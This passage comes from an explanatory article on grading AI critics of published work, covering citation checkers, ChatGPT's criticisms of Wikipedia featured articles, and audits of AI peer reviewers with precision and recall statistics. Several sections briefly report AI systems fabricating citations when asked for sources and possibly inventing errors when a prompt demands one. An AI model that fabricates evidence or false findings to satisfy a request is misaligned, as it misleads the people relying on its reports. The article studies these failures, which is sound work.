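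Naboulsi therefore added a second stage, in which a language model with web search rechecked the citations that the program had called fabricated or unverifiable. This raised agreement on the 50 citations to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 citations, with more fabrications, the combined system reached a weighted accuracy of 72%, compared with 55% for calling every citation real.

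In the harder sample, the second stage was right 43 times out of 45 when it overruled the program and declared a citation real, but the system was right only 48 times out of 60 when it called a citation fabricated. A grader who uses a similar tool should therefore check accusations of fabrication before upholding them.

The worst results came from citations that the program had labeled real, which the second stage had not checked. Only 12 of 20 were real. Naboulsi then sent 6,852 such citations through the second stage too. A database match can evidently be misleading, so a grader still has to open the work and compare its authors and title. Naboulsi's rule for mismatches is sensible. A real work cited with the wrong year or journal still counts as real, but a real title combined with another work's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists.

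Of those 6,852 citations, 188 were marked unverifiable, and in at least 45 cases the second stage reported that a website had refused access. A verdict of "undecidable" should therefore come with a reason, so that readers can tell whether the source was inaccessible or didn't address the claim. If it was paywalled, someone with access may still be able to settle the question.

The second stage mainly corrected the results of the existence test. It could have labelled a citation as a real work that does not support the claim, but it never used that label across tens of thousands of citations. Given how often Li and colleagues found such failures, the model more likely missed them than had none to find. Naboulsi notes that for court cases, it tended to confirm only that a case of that name existed.

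The tool's standards also changed during the work. Among answers to questions about well-known publications, the share of re-examined citations that it judged real fell from 66% to 55% partway through, although the mix of material had hardly changed. Anyone who runs a tool like this over a long list should run some early claims again at the end. One person made all the human labels in the study, so the accuracy figures depend on that person's judgement.

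### Hard cases from Wikipedia

ChatGPT criticized the Siege of Tunis entry after finding an online text of Polybius. The deciding source, the 2007 book by Hoyos that the entry cited, was offline, and Bayer suspects that ChatGPT had no access to it. The citation of Polybius passes the first two tests, since his history exists and ChatGPT was right that he names no month. It fails on applicability, because one ancient author's silence doesn't show that a modern historian's reconstruction is wrong. The entry itself dropped Hoyos's hedge about the date, which could be called a minor omission or, more strictly, a key one.

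A grader without the book should have marked the criticism undecidable instead of upholding it because the only readable source favoured the critic. Critics can be expected to do worse on subjects whose best literature is in print. One editor who discussed the experiment thought the tool "useless for anything that requires reading a book", but that is too harsh if the grader has a good library.

Chris Pratt's place on the list of sexiest men is harder to check, because the article's source supports the sentence but is probably mistaken. Bayer filed the case under the Wikipedia editors' phrase "verifiability, not truth". But ChatGPT had claimed that *People* magazine published no ranking, rather than disputing the citation, and the primary source for that claim is the magazine's own 2014 coverage. Bayer had read only what was available online, so "undecidable" was a fair verdict at the time.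 The record should name the print coverage as the document that might settle the question. That note makes the verdict easy to reopen when someone confirms the point, as a reader later did for Bayer.

The Nizaa entry would mislead a grader who only compared wording, because its source defined "Bantoid" differently from Wikipedia. The entry's citation and ChatGPT's sources both look sound, and no primary source can resolve the conflict between them. The grader has to find how each document defines the term and decide which definition the article's readers will assume. In this case readers would assume Wikipedia's definition, so the criticism was correct even though the entry repeated its source faithfully.

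Numbers can also seem to conflict when they measure different things. An editor who used ChatGPT to look for errors in another article got conflicting figures for the size of something, apparently because some sources counted only land and others included water. When another editor asked Google's Gemini about the German battleship *Pommern*, it reported a contradiction between a crew of 743 and the loss of 839 men at the Battle of Jutland, but the smaller figure was the ship's designed complement and the crew had grown in wartime. When two figures disagree, it helps to find out what each one measures before looking for a third.

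The year 1988 in the redshift entry was correct because it referred to the start of the work that revealed the universe's accelerating expansion, not to the publication of the results. Bayer agreed with ChatGPT that the publication year would be better to highlight, but rejected the criticism because ChatGPT had called 1988 an error.

His verdict is defensible, although a quick reader could easily think that astronomers knew about the acceleration in 1988. The best record would be "incorrect", with a note that the sentence could be clearer. An editor can act on the note, and the critic gets no credit for finding a false date.

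### Errors in the citations themselves

Nakken and colleagues tested whether the references in published articles support the claims they are cited for. They checked all seven scientific articles in the first 2024 issue of *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, obtaining the full text of all 229 references and comparing each with the sentence that cited it.

They classed 63 references (27.5%) as improper, but 17 of these were accurate and only second-hand, meaning that the article cited one paper for a fact which that paper had taken from another. The other 46 (20.1% of all references) contained an error. In 21 of them (9.2% of all references) the error was major, an average of three per article. In 17 of those 21, the cited paper did not contain the stated fact or did not support it.

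The articles all came from one issue of one journal, and the reviewers acknowledge that their ratings were partly subjective. Earlier studies they cite found error rates from 13.6% to 84.1%, using different definitions of an error, so the 20% is not a reliable estimate for newspapers or encyclopedias. But even the lowest of those rates is too high for a grader to skip step 3.

The reviewers' treatment of second-hand citations is worth copying. When an article cited one paper for a statement that came from another, they searched the original as well. Three of the 20 second-hand citations were inaccurate, so a checker who finds the statement in the cited paper may still need to check the original.

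Nakken and colleagues also gave their classification to ChatGPT, which could not open the references and instead offered ratings based on "well-established knowledge". Such ratings may be right, but they reflect how plausible a citation sounds.

The critic's references need at least as much suspicion. People often ask an AI system to cite sources for its objections, but this can lead it to invent them. In Naboulsi's main experiment, asking post-trained models (language models further trained to act as assistants) for at least two citations raised the share of answers containing a fabricated citation from about 34% to 74%. Those were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so a leading system that searches the web will probably invent far fewer citations. Links that lead to real pages still need the fidelity and applicability tests.

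A critic can also cite a real paper that its journal has retracted. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers on record (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether its journal had retracted it, and explain why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Three tools marketed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none.

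The most important failures for grading are those where nobody asked about retraction, since a critic will seldom mention a retraction unless asked. Depending on the tool, two to eight of the 15 retracted papers appeared in the overviews or lists without a warning. The marking was strict, and an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. Newer tools may do better, but looking up a paper in the Retraction Watch database, from which Labenbacher and colleagues drew their sample, takes about a minute. It makes sense to do this as part of the existence test, much as Li and colleagues check whether a law is still in force.

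When a source has been retracted, the verdict depends on what the critic claimed. A claim that a retracted 2015 trial reported a benefit is still correct if the trial did report one. If the critic claimed that the treatment works, the grader can no longer use the trial as evidence. The retraction alone doesn't make that claim incorrect, because other studies may have found the same benefit. The grader has to look for them before choosing between "incorrect" and "undecidable".

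## How often have AI critiques of published work been right?

In three audits, people checked long lists of AI criticisms one by one and judged 68% to 86% of them right. The lowest figure is for Wikipedia entries and the others are for research papers. The audits differed in the kind of article, the instructions given to the AI, and the standard for counting a criticism as right.

### Wikipedia's featured articles

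Bayer's experiment began with a remark by Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, who wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found at least one error on almost every Wikipedia page he had checked. Brown had used whatever pages he happened to be reading. Bayer wanted the hardest test he could think of, so he chose featured articles, the 0.1% of entries that Wikipedia's editors have rated highest after a review that covers accuracy. Each day for a month, near the end of an article's day on the main page or shortly afterwards, he gave ChatGPT the link and Brown's prompt, "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page". He used GPT-5 with the "Extended Thinking" setting and with web search available. He then checked every alleged error himself, often after reading up on the subject, and in most cases corrected the entry when he agreed.

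He found a valid error in 28 of the 31 articles, or 90%. His table of results contains 56 verdicts. He agreed with 38 of the alleged errors (68%), rejected 13 (23%), and marked four inconclusive and one not applicable.

The headline figure of 90% is the share of articles in which at least one of ChatGPT's criticisms was right, not the share of criticisms that were right. The entry on *Oriental Stories* counts as a success because of a remark about the magazine's title that ChatGPT called minor. Bayer rejected the two criticisms that came before it. The 68% also depends on how he counted. He gave a single verdict on ChatGPT's objections to the spelling of three plant names in the quelea entry. With a verdict for each name, the total would be 38 of 58, or 66%.

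Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page, which provides evidence for several of the confirmed errors that is independent of ChatGPT's sources. One entry said a snooker player had needed four snookers in the second-last frame of a 2019 final, and ChatGPT objected that the player had needed one. The page history shows that a week before the article was featured, an editor tidying the prose had changed "foul shots" to "four snookers", apparently by misreading "foul". The wrong floor count for 70 Pine Street seems to have come from vandalism in 2020. The entry on the Gunpowder Plot had confused the sheriff of Worcestershire with the sheriff of Worcester for almost 16 years. A grader can be much more confident in a verdict when they can see how the error got in than when they have only two conflicting websites.

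Bayer thought a few of the errors he fixed were nitpicky but considered the vast majority serious and important to correct. Other people might consider fewer of them serious. His corrections include a music critic's misspelt surname and the running time of a television episode, which the entry gave as 30 minutes and several listings give as 29.

### The false alarms and the prompt

Bayer didn't set out to classify ChatGPT's mistakes, and his explanations for them are tentative, but the 13 rejected criticisms fall into rough groups. In five, ChatGPT reported a fault in the page's text or layout that wasn't there, in most cases probably because OpenAI's software had garbled the page. For the supposedly missing hyphen in the Illinois opinion's title, Bayer also considered another possible cause, that language models have trouble with individual characters.

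In another four, ChatGPT had a fact right that didn't make the entry wrong, including the plant names in the quelea entry and the date of 1988 in the redshift entry. The last four have little in common. They include the distance from Tell es-Sakan to the sea and the date in the Siege of Tunis entry.

The prompt may also have contributed to the false criticisms. It required ChatGPT to name an error, and ChatGPT named at least one for all 31 articles, including the three in which Bayer could confirm none. A model that has to name an error might make one up when it finds nothing wrong.

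His table gives some reason to doubt that this explains most of the false alarms. ChatGPT made a single criticism of 11 articles, and he agreed with all 11. It made 45 criticisms of the other 20 articles, and 27 of them were right (60%). Nine of the 13 rejected criticisms came after ChatGPT had already listed another criticism of the same article, and so had nominally done what the prompt asked. Bayer made the same point to an editor who accused the tool of inventing things when it couldn't find an answer online. He replied that ChatGPT had already found a separate, real error in the case they were discussing.

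This isn't conclusive. A model may not list its criticisms in the order it found them, and the words "at least one" could have encouraged it to list more. To measure the effect, someone would have to rerun the same articles with a prompt that allows the answer "no errors found", an option the experiment didn't include. Until then, it seems wise to give an AI critic that option and to be more suspicious of its second and third criticisms than of its first.

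### One editor's verdicts

Bayer has made more than 50,000 edits to Wikipedia since 2003, many of them to correct factual errors, so he was well qualified to grade the criticisms. But he was the only grader, and he knew that every criticism came from ChatGPT.

Bayer published every verdict with links, and other editors disputed some of them. Wehwalt, who disagreed that the fourpence entry contained an error, replaced Bayer's new sentence about five and a half hours after he added it. The Georg Karo entry's main author also followed up one of the corrections, but those edits added context and clarifications. A reader confirmed that ChatGPT had probably been right about *People* magazine and Chris Pratt, a criticism which Bayer had not accepted. Reversing the fourpence verdict would lower the share of articles with an error only to 87%, and accepting the Pratt criticism would raise the share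 of right criticisms only to 70%. But only a handful of the 56 verdicts drew any comment, and the lack of comment on the rest is weak evidence that anyone checked them.

The loudest complaint was about the headline, "AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles", which one editor called "almost grotesquely misleading" because the experiment had covered only 31 of more than 6,800 featured articles. Bayer replied that a sample is representative if it is unbiased, whatever its size. He is right, but another editor gave reasons to think this one was biased. The people who schedule the main page aim for variety, which over-represents small subject areas, and they tend to pick articles that gained their rating more recently than average. Appearing on the main page also attracts vandals, such as the one behind "Bustington". These biases matter most for the claim about how many articles contain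 errors, and seem less likely to have much effect on the reliability of ChatGPT's criticisms.

AI criticisms of Wikipedia were right less often in the study that estimated how often facts in English Wikipedia contradict each other. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports that the researchers ran an AI system called CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It marked 44 as possibly inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 52%. CLAIRE is meant to find candidates for a person to review, so its makers could tolerate more false alarms than someone who asks a chatbot for errors and expects to act on the answer.

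### Published papers on AI

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers, drawn at random from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal TMLR. One GPT-5 reviewer read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations, and tables that contradicted the text. A second rechecked each item and removed those it considered false alarms. It also marked mistakes as "substantive" if they might change some of the results or their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader. Both reviewers were instructed to ignore novelty, experimental design and writing quality.

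The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Bianchi and colleagues randomly sampled 60 papers with at least one flagged substantive mistake and divided them among themselves to check. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes, or 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, so about two-thirds were minor, even though the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake in every sampled paper.

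Grading a criticism can require doing mathematics rather than checking a source. One paper claimed that its neural network always represents two different graphs (sets of points, some of them linked) differently, as long as the functions inside the network never turn two different inputs into the same output. The checker objected to a step in the proof, and the human grader showed that the theorem itself is false.

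The counterexample uses two graphs, each made of two unconnected points. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second. The network has one layer, which swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and it builds its representation from all the numbers before and after that layer. In the first graph, the layer changes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. In the second, it changes 1 to 0 and 3 to 2. Both graphs therefore produce the same collection, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the network can't distinguish them.

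Proofs like this one are reassuring because a counterexample is valid whoever writes it down, and the graders had a stake in the outcome. They had built the checker, they knew that each criticism came from it, and a high score made for a better paper. Some of the other items on the list depend on the grader's judgment, particularly the 31% of flagged mistakes that concern the text, where a grader may have to decide whether a definition is wrong or only imprecise. The graders also had to call each criticism either a real mistake or a false positive, with no option like Bayer's "inconclusive".

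The grading was also limited to papers with a substantive flag, which were about 27% of the 2,500, going by the figures for each venue. The checker's accuracy on the other 73% could be lower, if those papers contain fewer real mistakes, or higher, if some of the substantive flags came from papers that the software had trouble reading.

The checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, but this doesn't show that almost every published AI paper contains a mistake. It also raised 53 false alarms in 60 papers, nearly one each, and a checker like that will often flag a flawless paper. Bianchi and colleagues also report that mistakes rose from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. They found an increase even when the checker saw only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation. Comparing years this way assumes that the checker was equally accurate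 for every year, and 60 papers spread over three venues and eight years are too few to test that.

The false alarms resemble those on Wikipedia. The software that converted the PDFs to text lost a square root sign in one paper, so the checker flagged a formula that was correct on the page. In another paper, the conversion made an algorithm's indentation misleading, and the checker attached an "else" to the wrong "if". Unusual notation in some papers also caused false alarms. One paper explicitly defined *Z* as a set of probabilities, but the checker misinterpreted it, perhaps because other papers use the letter differently.

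### Planted errors and proposed fixes

Bianchi and colleagues also tested how many errors the checker misses, which Bayer could not do. They took five papers that at least one of them had co-written, made three copies of each, and planted six errors in every copy. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of the 90 planted errors. It did best on formulas (67%) and worst on references to the wrong equation, table or figure (54%), although these differences are based on small numbers of errors.

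The real rate could well be lower. A mistake in a published paper has already got past its authors and reviewers, so it may be harder to spot than one inserted for a test. However, some of the planted errors took specialist knowledge to find, so the test wasn't easy.

The checker had no search tool, so it could compare a paper only with itself and with what GPT-5 had learned in training. That training was sometimes enough. For example, the checker correctly objected when one paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs, about a hundred times too many. But the 83% figure is weak evidence of how accurate criticisms are when they depend on outside documents, as much of ChatGPT's output on Wikipedia did.

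The checker also proposed corrections. Of 240 confirmed mistakes, it offered a fix for 207 and replied "No immediate fix" for the rest. Human graders accepted 157 of the fixes, which is 75.8% of those offered but only 65% of the mistakes. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by saying that the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. An author who applied every fix without checking would have introduced or kept a fault about one time in four.

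### Reviews of Nature-family papers

Both audits described so far left out criticisms that depend on a specialist's judgement, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied such criticisms in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals' peer reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) wrote the rest.

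The human and AI reviewers all read the manuscript as it stood before peer review. These early manuscripts were available on a preprint site, and the journals had published their human reviewers' reports. Each model could open the supplementary files and any code that came with the paper. It could also search the web, but not the publishers' sites, where it might have found the finished paper or the human reviews. It then wrote up to five criticisms, each with quotations as evidence.

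The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem exists in the manuscript and the reviewer states it clearly. They rated correct criticisms 0 (better left out), 1 (a typo, for instance) or 2 (fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper) for significance. If a criticism scored at least 1, they then judged whether the evidence was sufficient. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages over papers, and its last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 and had sufficient evidence.

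| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but when they were right, they tended to raise more important points. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human, and the other two models roughly matched them. The best human reviewers were also wrong or unclear in about 8% of cases, so nobody should expect an AI critic to be perfect.

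The scientists chose the best human reviewer after grading the reviewers' criticisms, so the top row shows the best of two or three people on most papers. Each AI model had one attempt and no such selection, which makes GPT-5.2's result more impressive.

Other features of the design favour one side or the other in ways that are hard to measure. Human reviewers often ask questions, such as whether the author would advise using a particular family of methods, and it is difficult for a question like that to be incorrect. The AI reviewers had to assert that something was wrong. They were also limited to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues describe this limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could equally have helped, since it let the AI drop its weakest points, and ChatGPT's later criticisms on Wikipedia did worse than its first.

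The graders could probably also tell which reviews were AI-written. The AI reviews followed a fixed pattern of claim, quotation and comment, and at the end of each paper the graders had to say which AI reviewers matched the best human. Graders with strong feelings about AI reviewing could therefore have graded the AI reviews too generously or too harshly.

### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 written comments from scientists on the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The most common complaint, made in 54 of them, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The grader agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the experiment was at CERN, which keeps such material internally and doesn't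 expect authors to release it. In another 46 comments, scientists complained that the AI reviewers' demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

In 37 comments, the AI reviewer misread the manuscript, saying something was missing that the grader found there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the grader cited the lines where the paper described a calibration procedure for that bias, including an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the AI models' limited memory. When the manuscript, its supplements and the code are too much to hold at once, the software summarises what it has read and loses details. A claim that a long article "never mentions X" is therefore worth checking first against the full text and every supplement.

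The models were most useful for tedious work. Scientists praised them 45 times for catching statistical and methodological problems and 28 times for reading the submitted code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's central equation with its algorithm and code, and found that a reader couldn't tell which version the researchers had run. No other reviewer had checked this. The grader was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long.

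No reviewer's list of criticisms was close to complete. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points in a given human review, and a second human reviewer raised about 26%. GPT-5.4 judged which criticisms matched, agreeing with hand labels 93% of the time on a test set. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. So, at least for these papers, an AI criticism that no human reviewer made was not much more likely to be wrong than one that a human also made. When two AI reviewers reviewed the same paper, about 21% of the possible pairings of their criticisms made the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans, so a second AI review adds less than a second human one.

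### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The figures of 68% for Wikipedia, 83% for AI papers and 82% to 86% for the Nature-family manuscripts don't show that AI systems criticise science better than they criticise encyclopedias.

One reason is that the share of a critic's criticisms that are right depends on how many errors there are to find. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60% of planted errors and raised roughly one false alarm per paper. If it kept both rates everywhere, then in a paper with five errors it would list three real ones and one false one, and be right 75% of the time. Across papers with one error each, it would average 0.6 real errors for every false alarm, and be right 38% of the time. Featured articles have been through a review and a day on the main page, while Kim and colleagues used manuscripts that reviewers had not yet improved. The same AI reviewers would probably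 be right less often on the published versions.

The rules for counting matter as much. Bayer's 68% includes in its total five criticisms that he left undecided. Excluding them, as a grader with only two options would have to, raises the figure to 75%. Also excluding the five faults that ChatGPT wrongly saw on the page raises it to 83%, which happens to match the checker's score on AI papers. This second adjustment is unfair to the checker, whose own score includes papers that software had garbled. Kim and colleagues counted a true but unclear criticism as incorrect and a true but pointless one as correct. The other two audits had no such rule about clarity.

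The critics' tasks also differed. ChatGPT had to find an error somewhere on the page and answered in a single pass. The checker for AI papers was instructed to avoid matters of opinion, and a second model removed doubtful items before anyone saw them. That filter alone could account for much of the difference from the Wikipedia results, but finding out would require a run with it switched off.

Changing the grader can change a score more than any of this. Kim and colleagues later turned their study into a benchmark in which an AI system grades criticisms on the same three questions. The AI grader passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three, while the scientists had passed 60%. It passed 75% of Claude Opus 4.5's criticisms, compared with the scientists' 53%, and 53% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, compared with their 50%. The benchmark used slightly fewer papers and may have used new reviews, but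 those differences seem too small to explain the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2.

Both graders' scores put the three models in the same order, although the percentages differed. Comparing critics within one audit, where the articles, graders and rules are the same, is therefore much more reliable than comparing them across audits. Anyone choosing between two AI critics would learn more by giving both the same twenty articles and grading the results together than by looking up their published scores.

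## How are the verdicts turned into a score?

Graders usually summarise their verdicts with two numbers. Precision is the share of the critic's criticisms that are right, and recall is the share of the article's real errors that the critic found.

precision = right criticisms / all criticisms

recall = real errors found / all real errors

If an article contains ten errors, and a critic makes eight criticisms of which six correctly identify different errors, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. F1 combines the two:

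F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 67%. F1 is useful for ranking critics, but critics with the same F1 can differ in ways that matter to editors. A critic with 90% precision and 30% recall has an F1 of 45%, and so does one with 30% precision and 90% recall. An editor could trust most of what the first critic says but would miss most of the errors. With the second, the editor would have to discard seven of every ten criticisms. It therefore seems better to report precision and recall separately.

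The raw counts are worth reporting too, because precision can get worse even when readers have fewer false alarms to deal with. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI reviewers on 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. When they replaced a one-sentence prompt with long instructions, GPT-5.5's false alarms on the unaltered machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9. But its total criticisms fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

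### MetaCritique and its reference critique

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper that describes this scheme for critiques. Its method, MetaCritique, grades critiques of language models' answers. GPT-4 splits a critique into atomic claims, and precision is the share of those claims that are factual.

Recall requires a list of claims the critic should have made. To produce it, GPT-4 writes a reference critique of the same answer and splits that into claims too. Recall is the share of these claims that the graded critique states or implies.

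Sun and colleagues tested the method on 300 critiques of 100 answers. GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as one person's labels matched another's.

Recall is unreliable when the reference is incomplete, and it can rank critics in the wrong order. Suppose an article has ten errors and the reference lists six of them. A critic that finds four errors, all on the list, scores 67%, although its true recall is 40%. A critic that finds six errors, only two of them on the list, scores 33%, although its true recall is 60%. If the reference also contains a false criticism, a critic loses recall for not repeating it.

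Short critiques are also at a disadvantage. The human critiques in the test averaged 3.3 claims and the references averaged 7.0, so a typical human critique could hardly cover more than half of its reference, no matter how good its points were.

For published articles, the gaps in a reference critique could be large. Human reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues raised only about a quarter of each other's points, so one expert's critique would make a poor reference. Pooling several critiques helps, but it still leaves out any point that all the reviewers missed.

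### Articles or criticisms?

In Bayer's experiment on Wikipedia, ChatGPT found at least one real error in 28 of 31 articles (90%), and 38 of its 56 criticisms (68%) were judged correct. The first percentage helps someone decide whether to run ChatGPT on an article at all, while the second helps an editor decide whether to believe a particular criticism. Neither measures recall, because nobody knows how many errors the 31 articles contained.

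A critic can raise the share of articles with at least one right criticism by making more criticisms per article, without becoming any more accurate. If each criticism had a 68% chance of being right, independently of the others, a critic that made one per article would have at least one right in 68% of articles. With two per article, the share would be 90%, and with three it would be 97%.

The score also depends on how the verdicts are averaged. Dividing 38 by 56 gives every criticism the same weight, so articles with more criticisms count for more. Kim and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each paper and averaged those. Bayer's figure would probably be higher by that method, because ChatGPT was right on all 11 entries where it made only one criticism.

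### How uncertain is 68%?

A different month of featured articles would have produced a somewhat different percentage. A confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of criticisms, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 38/56 and *n* = 56, the interval is centered on 66.7% and extends 11.9 points either way, from about 55% to 79%. For any true share in this range, 38 out of 56 is within 1.96 standard errors of the expected result.

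The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer here but fails when *p* is close to 0 or 1. In the 11 entries with a single criticism, every criticism was right, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 11 cases are too few to show that the critic is always right. The Wilson interval runs from 74% to 100%.

Both formulas treat the 56 criticisms as independent, which they aren't. Criticisms of the same article share a subject, a set of sources and any fault in the software that read the page. For example, ChatGPT was wrong about when John Bullock Clark served in the Confederate Congress, and this affected two of its criticisms of his entry. In the extreme case, where all the criticisms of an article are right or wrong together, the 56 criticisms would carry no more information than 31 independent ones, and the interval would widen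 to at least 50% to 82%. The actual degree of dependence is presumably somewhere between none and this extreme.

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 31 articles at random from the original 31, allowing repeats, and includes every criticism of each article drawn. It calculates the precision, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Zubeldia and colleagues did this with 2,000 draws of whole papers.

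These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for a biased choice of articles or mistakes by the grader.

### Undecidable verdicts

Excluding Bayer's five undecided criticisms raises his figure from 68% to 75%, but this is a fair estimate only if the undecided criticisms are right about as often as the others. That is doubtful, because criticisms are often left undecided when the best source is unavailable, and a critic that couldn't read that source either is more likely to be wrong.

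It is safer to report precision twice, once counting all the undecided criticisms as wrong and once counting them all as right. For Bayer's table, this gives 68% (38 of 56) and 77% (43 of 56). A wide gap means that more library work could change the result. To include sampling error, one can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for the first figure and the upper end of the interval for the second, which gives a range from 55% to 86%.

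Published results sometimes include only the most favourable rate in the range. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most of their AI reviewers, but they count a criticism as a false positive only if their panel judged it clearly false. Criticisms that the panel called ambiguous count towards the total but not as false positives. The researchers plot the number of ambiguous criticisms, so a reader can work out the less favourable rate.

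### Weighting by importance

A grader may want a criticism about the main point of an article to count for more than one about a misspelt name. The weighted version of precision is

weighted precision = total weight of the right criticisms / total weight of all criticisms

Suppose a critic makes ten criticisms. Six are right and concern minor details, with a weight of 1 each. The other four wrongly allege errors in the article's central points, with a weight of 3 each. Unweighted precision is 60%, but weighted precision is 6/18, or 33%. The lower figure is a useful warning that the critic is reliable only about minor details.

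Wrong criticisms need weights too, based on how serious the alleged error would have been if it were real. Audits don't always collect these weights. Kim and colleagues, for example, rated significance only for correct criticisms, so their ratings can't be used to calculate a weighted precision.

The unweighted score should always appear beside the weighted one, because the weights are someone's opinion. If central errors had a weight of 2 instead of 3, the critic in the example would score 43% without any change in the verdicts. Graders should choose the weights before they see the results, or they may be tempted to favour a critic they like. The weighted score is also usually less certain than the unweighted one, because a few heavily weighted criticisms can dominate it.

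### Estimating recall with planted errors

Nobody knows how many real errors a published article contains, so researchers estimate recall by planting errors and measuring the share that the AI system finds. Bianchi and colleagues did this for their checker.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. Each model then tried to find its own errors in a fresh session, and the researchers discarded any it found. After this and some other filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. The final test has 713 altered papers with one planted error each.

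Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspect passages in each, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best. Its list included the planted error in 39.1% of papers, but the error was among the first three passages in only 19.2%. Someone with time to check only three passages per paper would find about half as many of the planted errors as someone who checked the full list. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with the error on its full list in 19.8% of papers.

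These rates should be lower than ordinary recall because the filter kept only errors that a model had already missed once. A few of the planted errors may also not have been errors. Human checkers rejected 8 of the 118 they examined, and a critic shouldn't lose credit for ignoring those.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, took more care to make sure a reader could find each error. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, and left evidence against each one in the paper. For instance, a speed-up might be changed to 2.5-fold in the abstract but left as 2.25-fold in the results section. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Telling them to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, neither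 model found any of the errors that reversed a trend.

Alharbi varied the model, the prompt and several other conditions, and ran everything three times, so each planted error could have been found in 72 reviews. Treating those 72 results as independent would make the findings look far more certain than they are, so he grouped them by error in the statistical analysis. Grouping them by paper would have been safer, since the average paper contained two or three errors.

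The two models were well behind the leading ones when Alharbi published, and newer models do much better on other tests. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. Results also vary widely between models. When given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

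The rate also depends on how hard the researcher makes the errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models quickly reached the top of the scale on his first set, so he made harder errors, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. With the harder set, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions.

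A planted-error test can't measure precision on its own. The best system in that test made 512 comments, and most of them did not match a planted error. Many of those could still have been right, because the original papers had other faults that nobody had checked.

### Are planted errors like natural ones?

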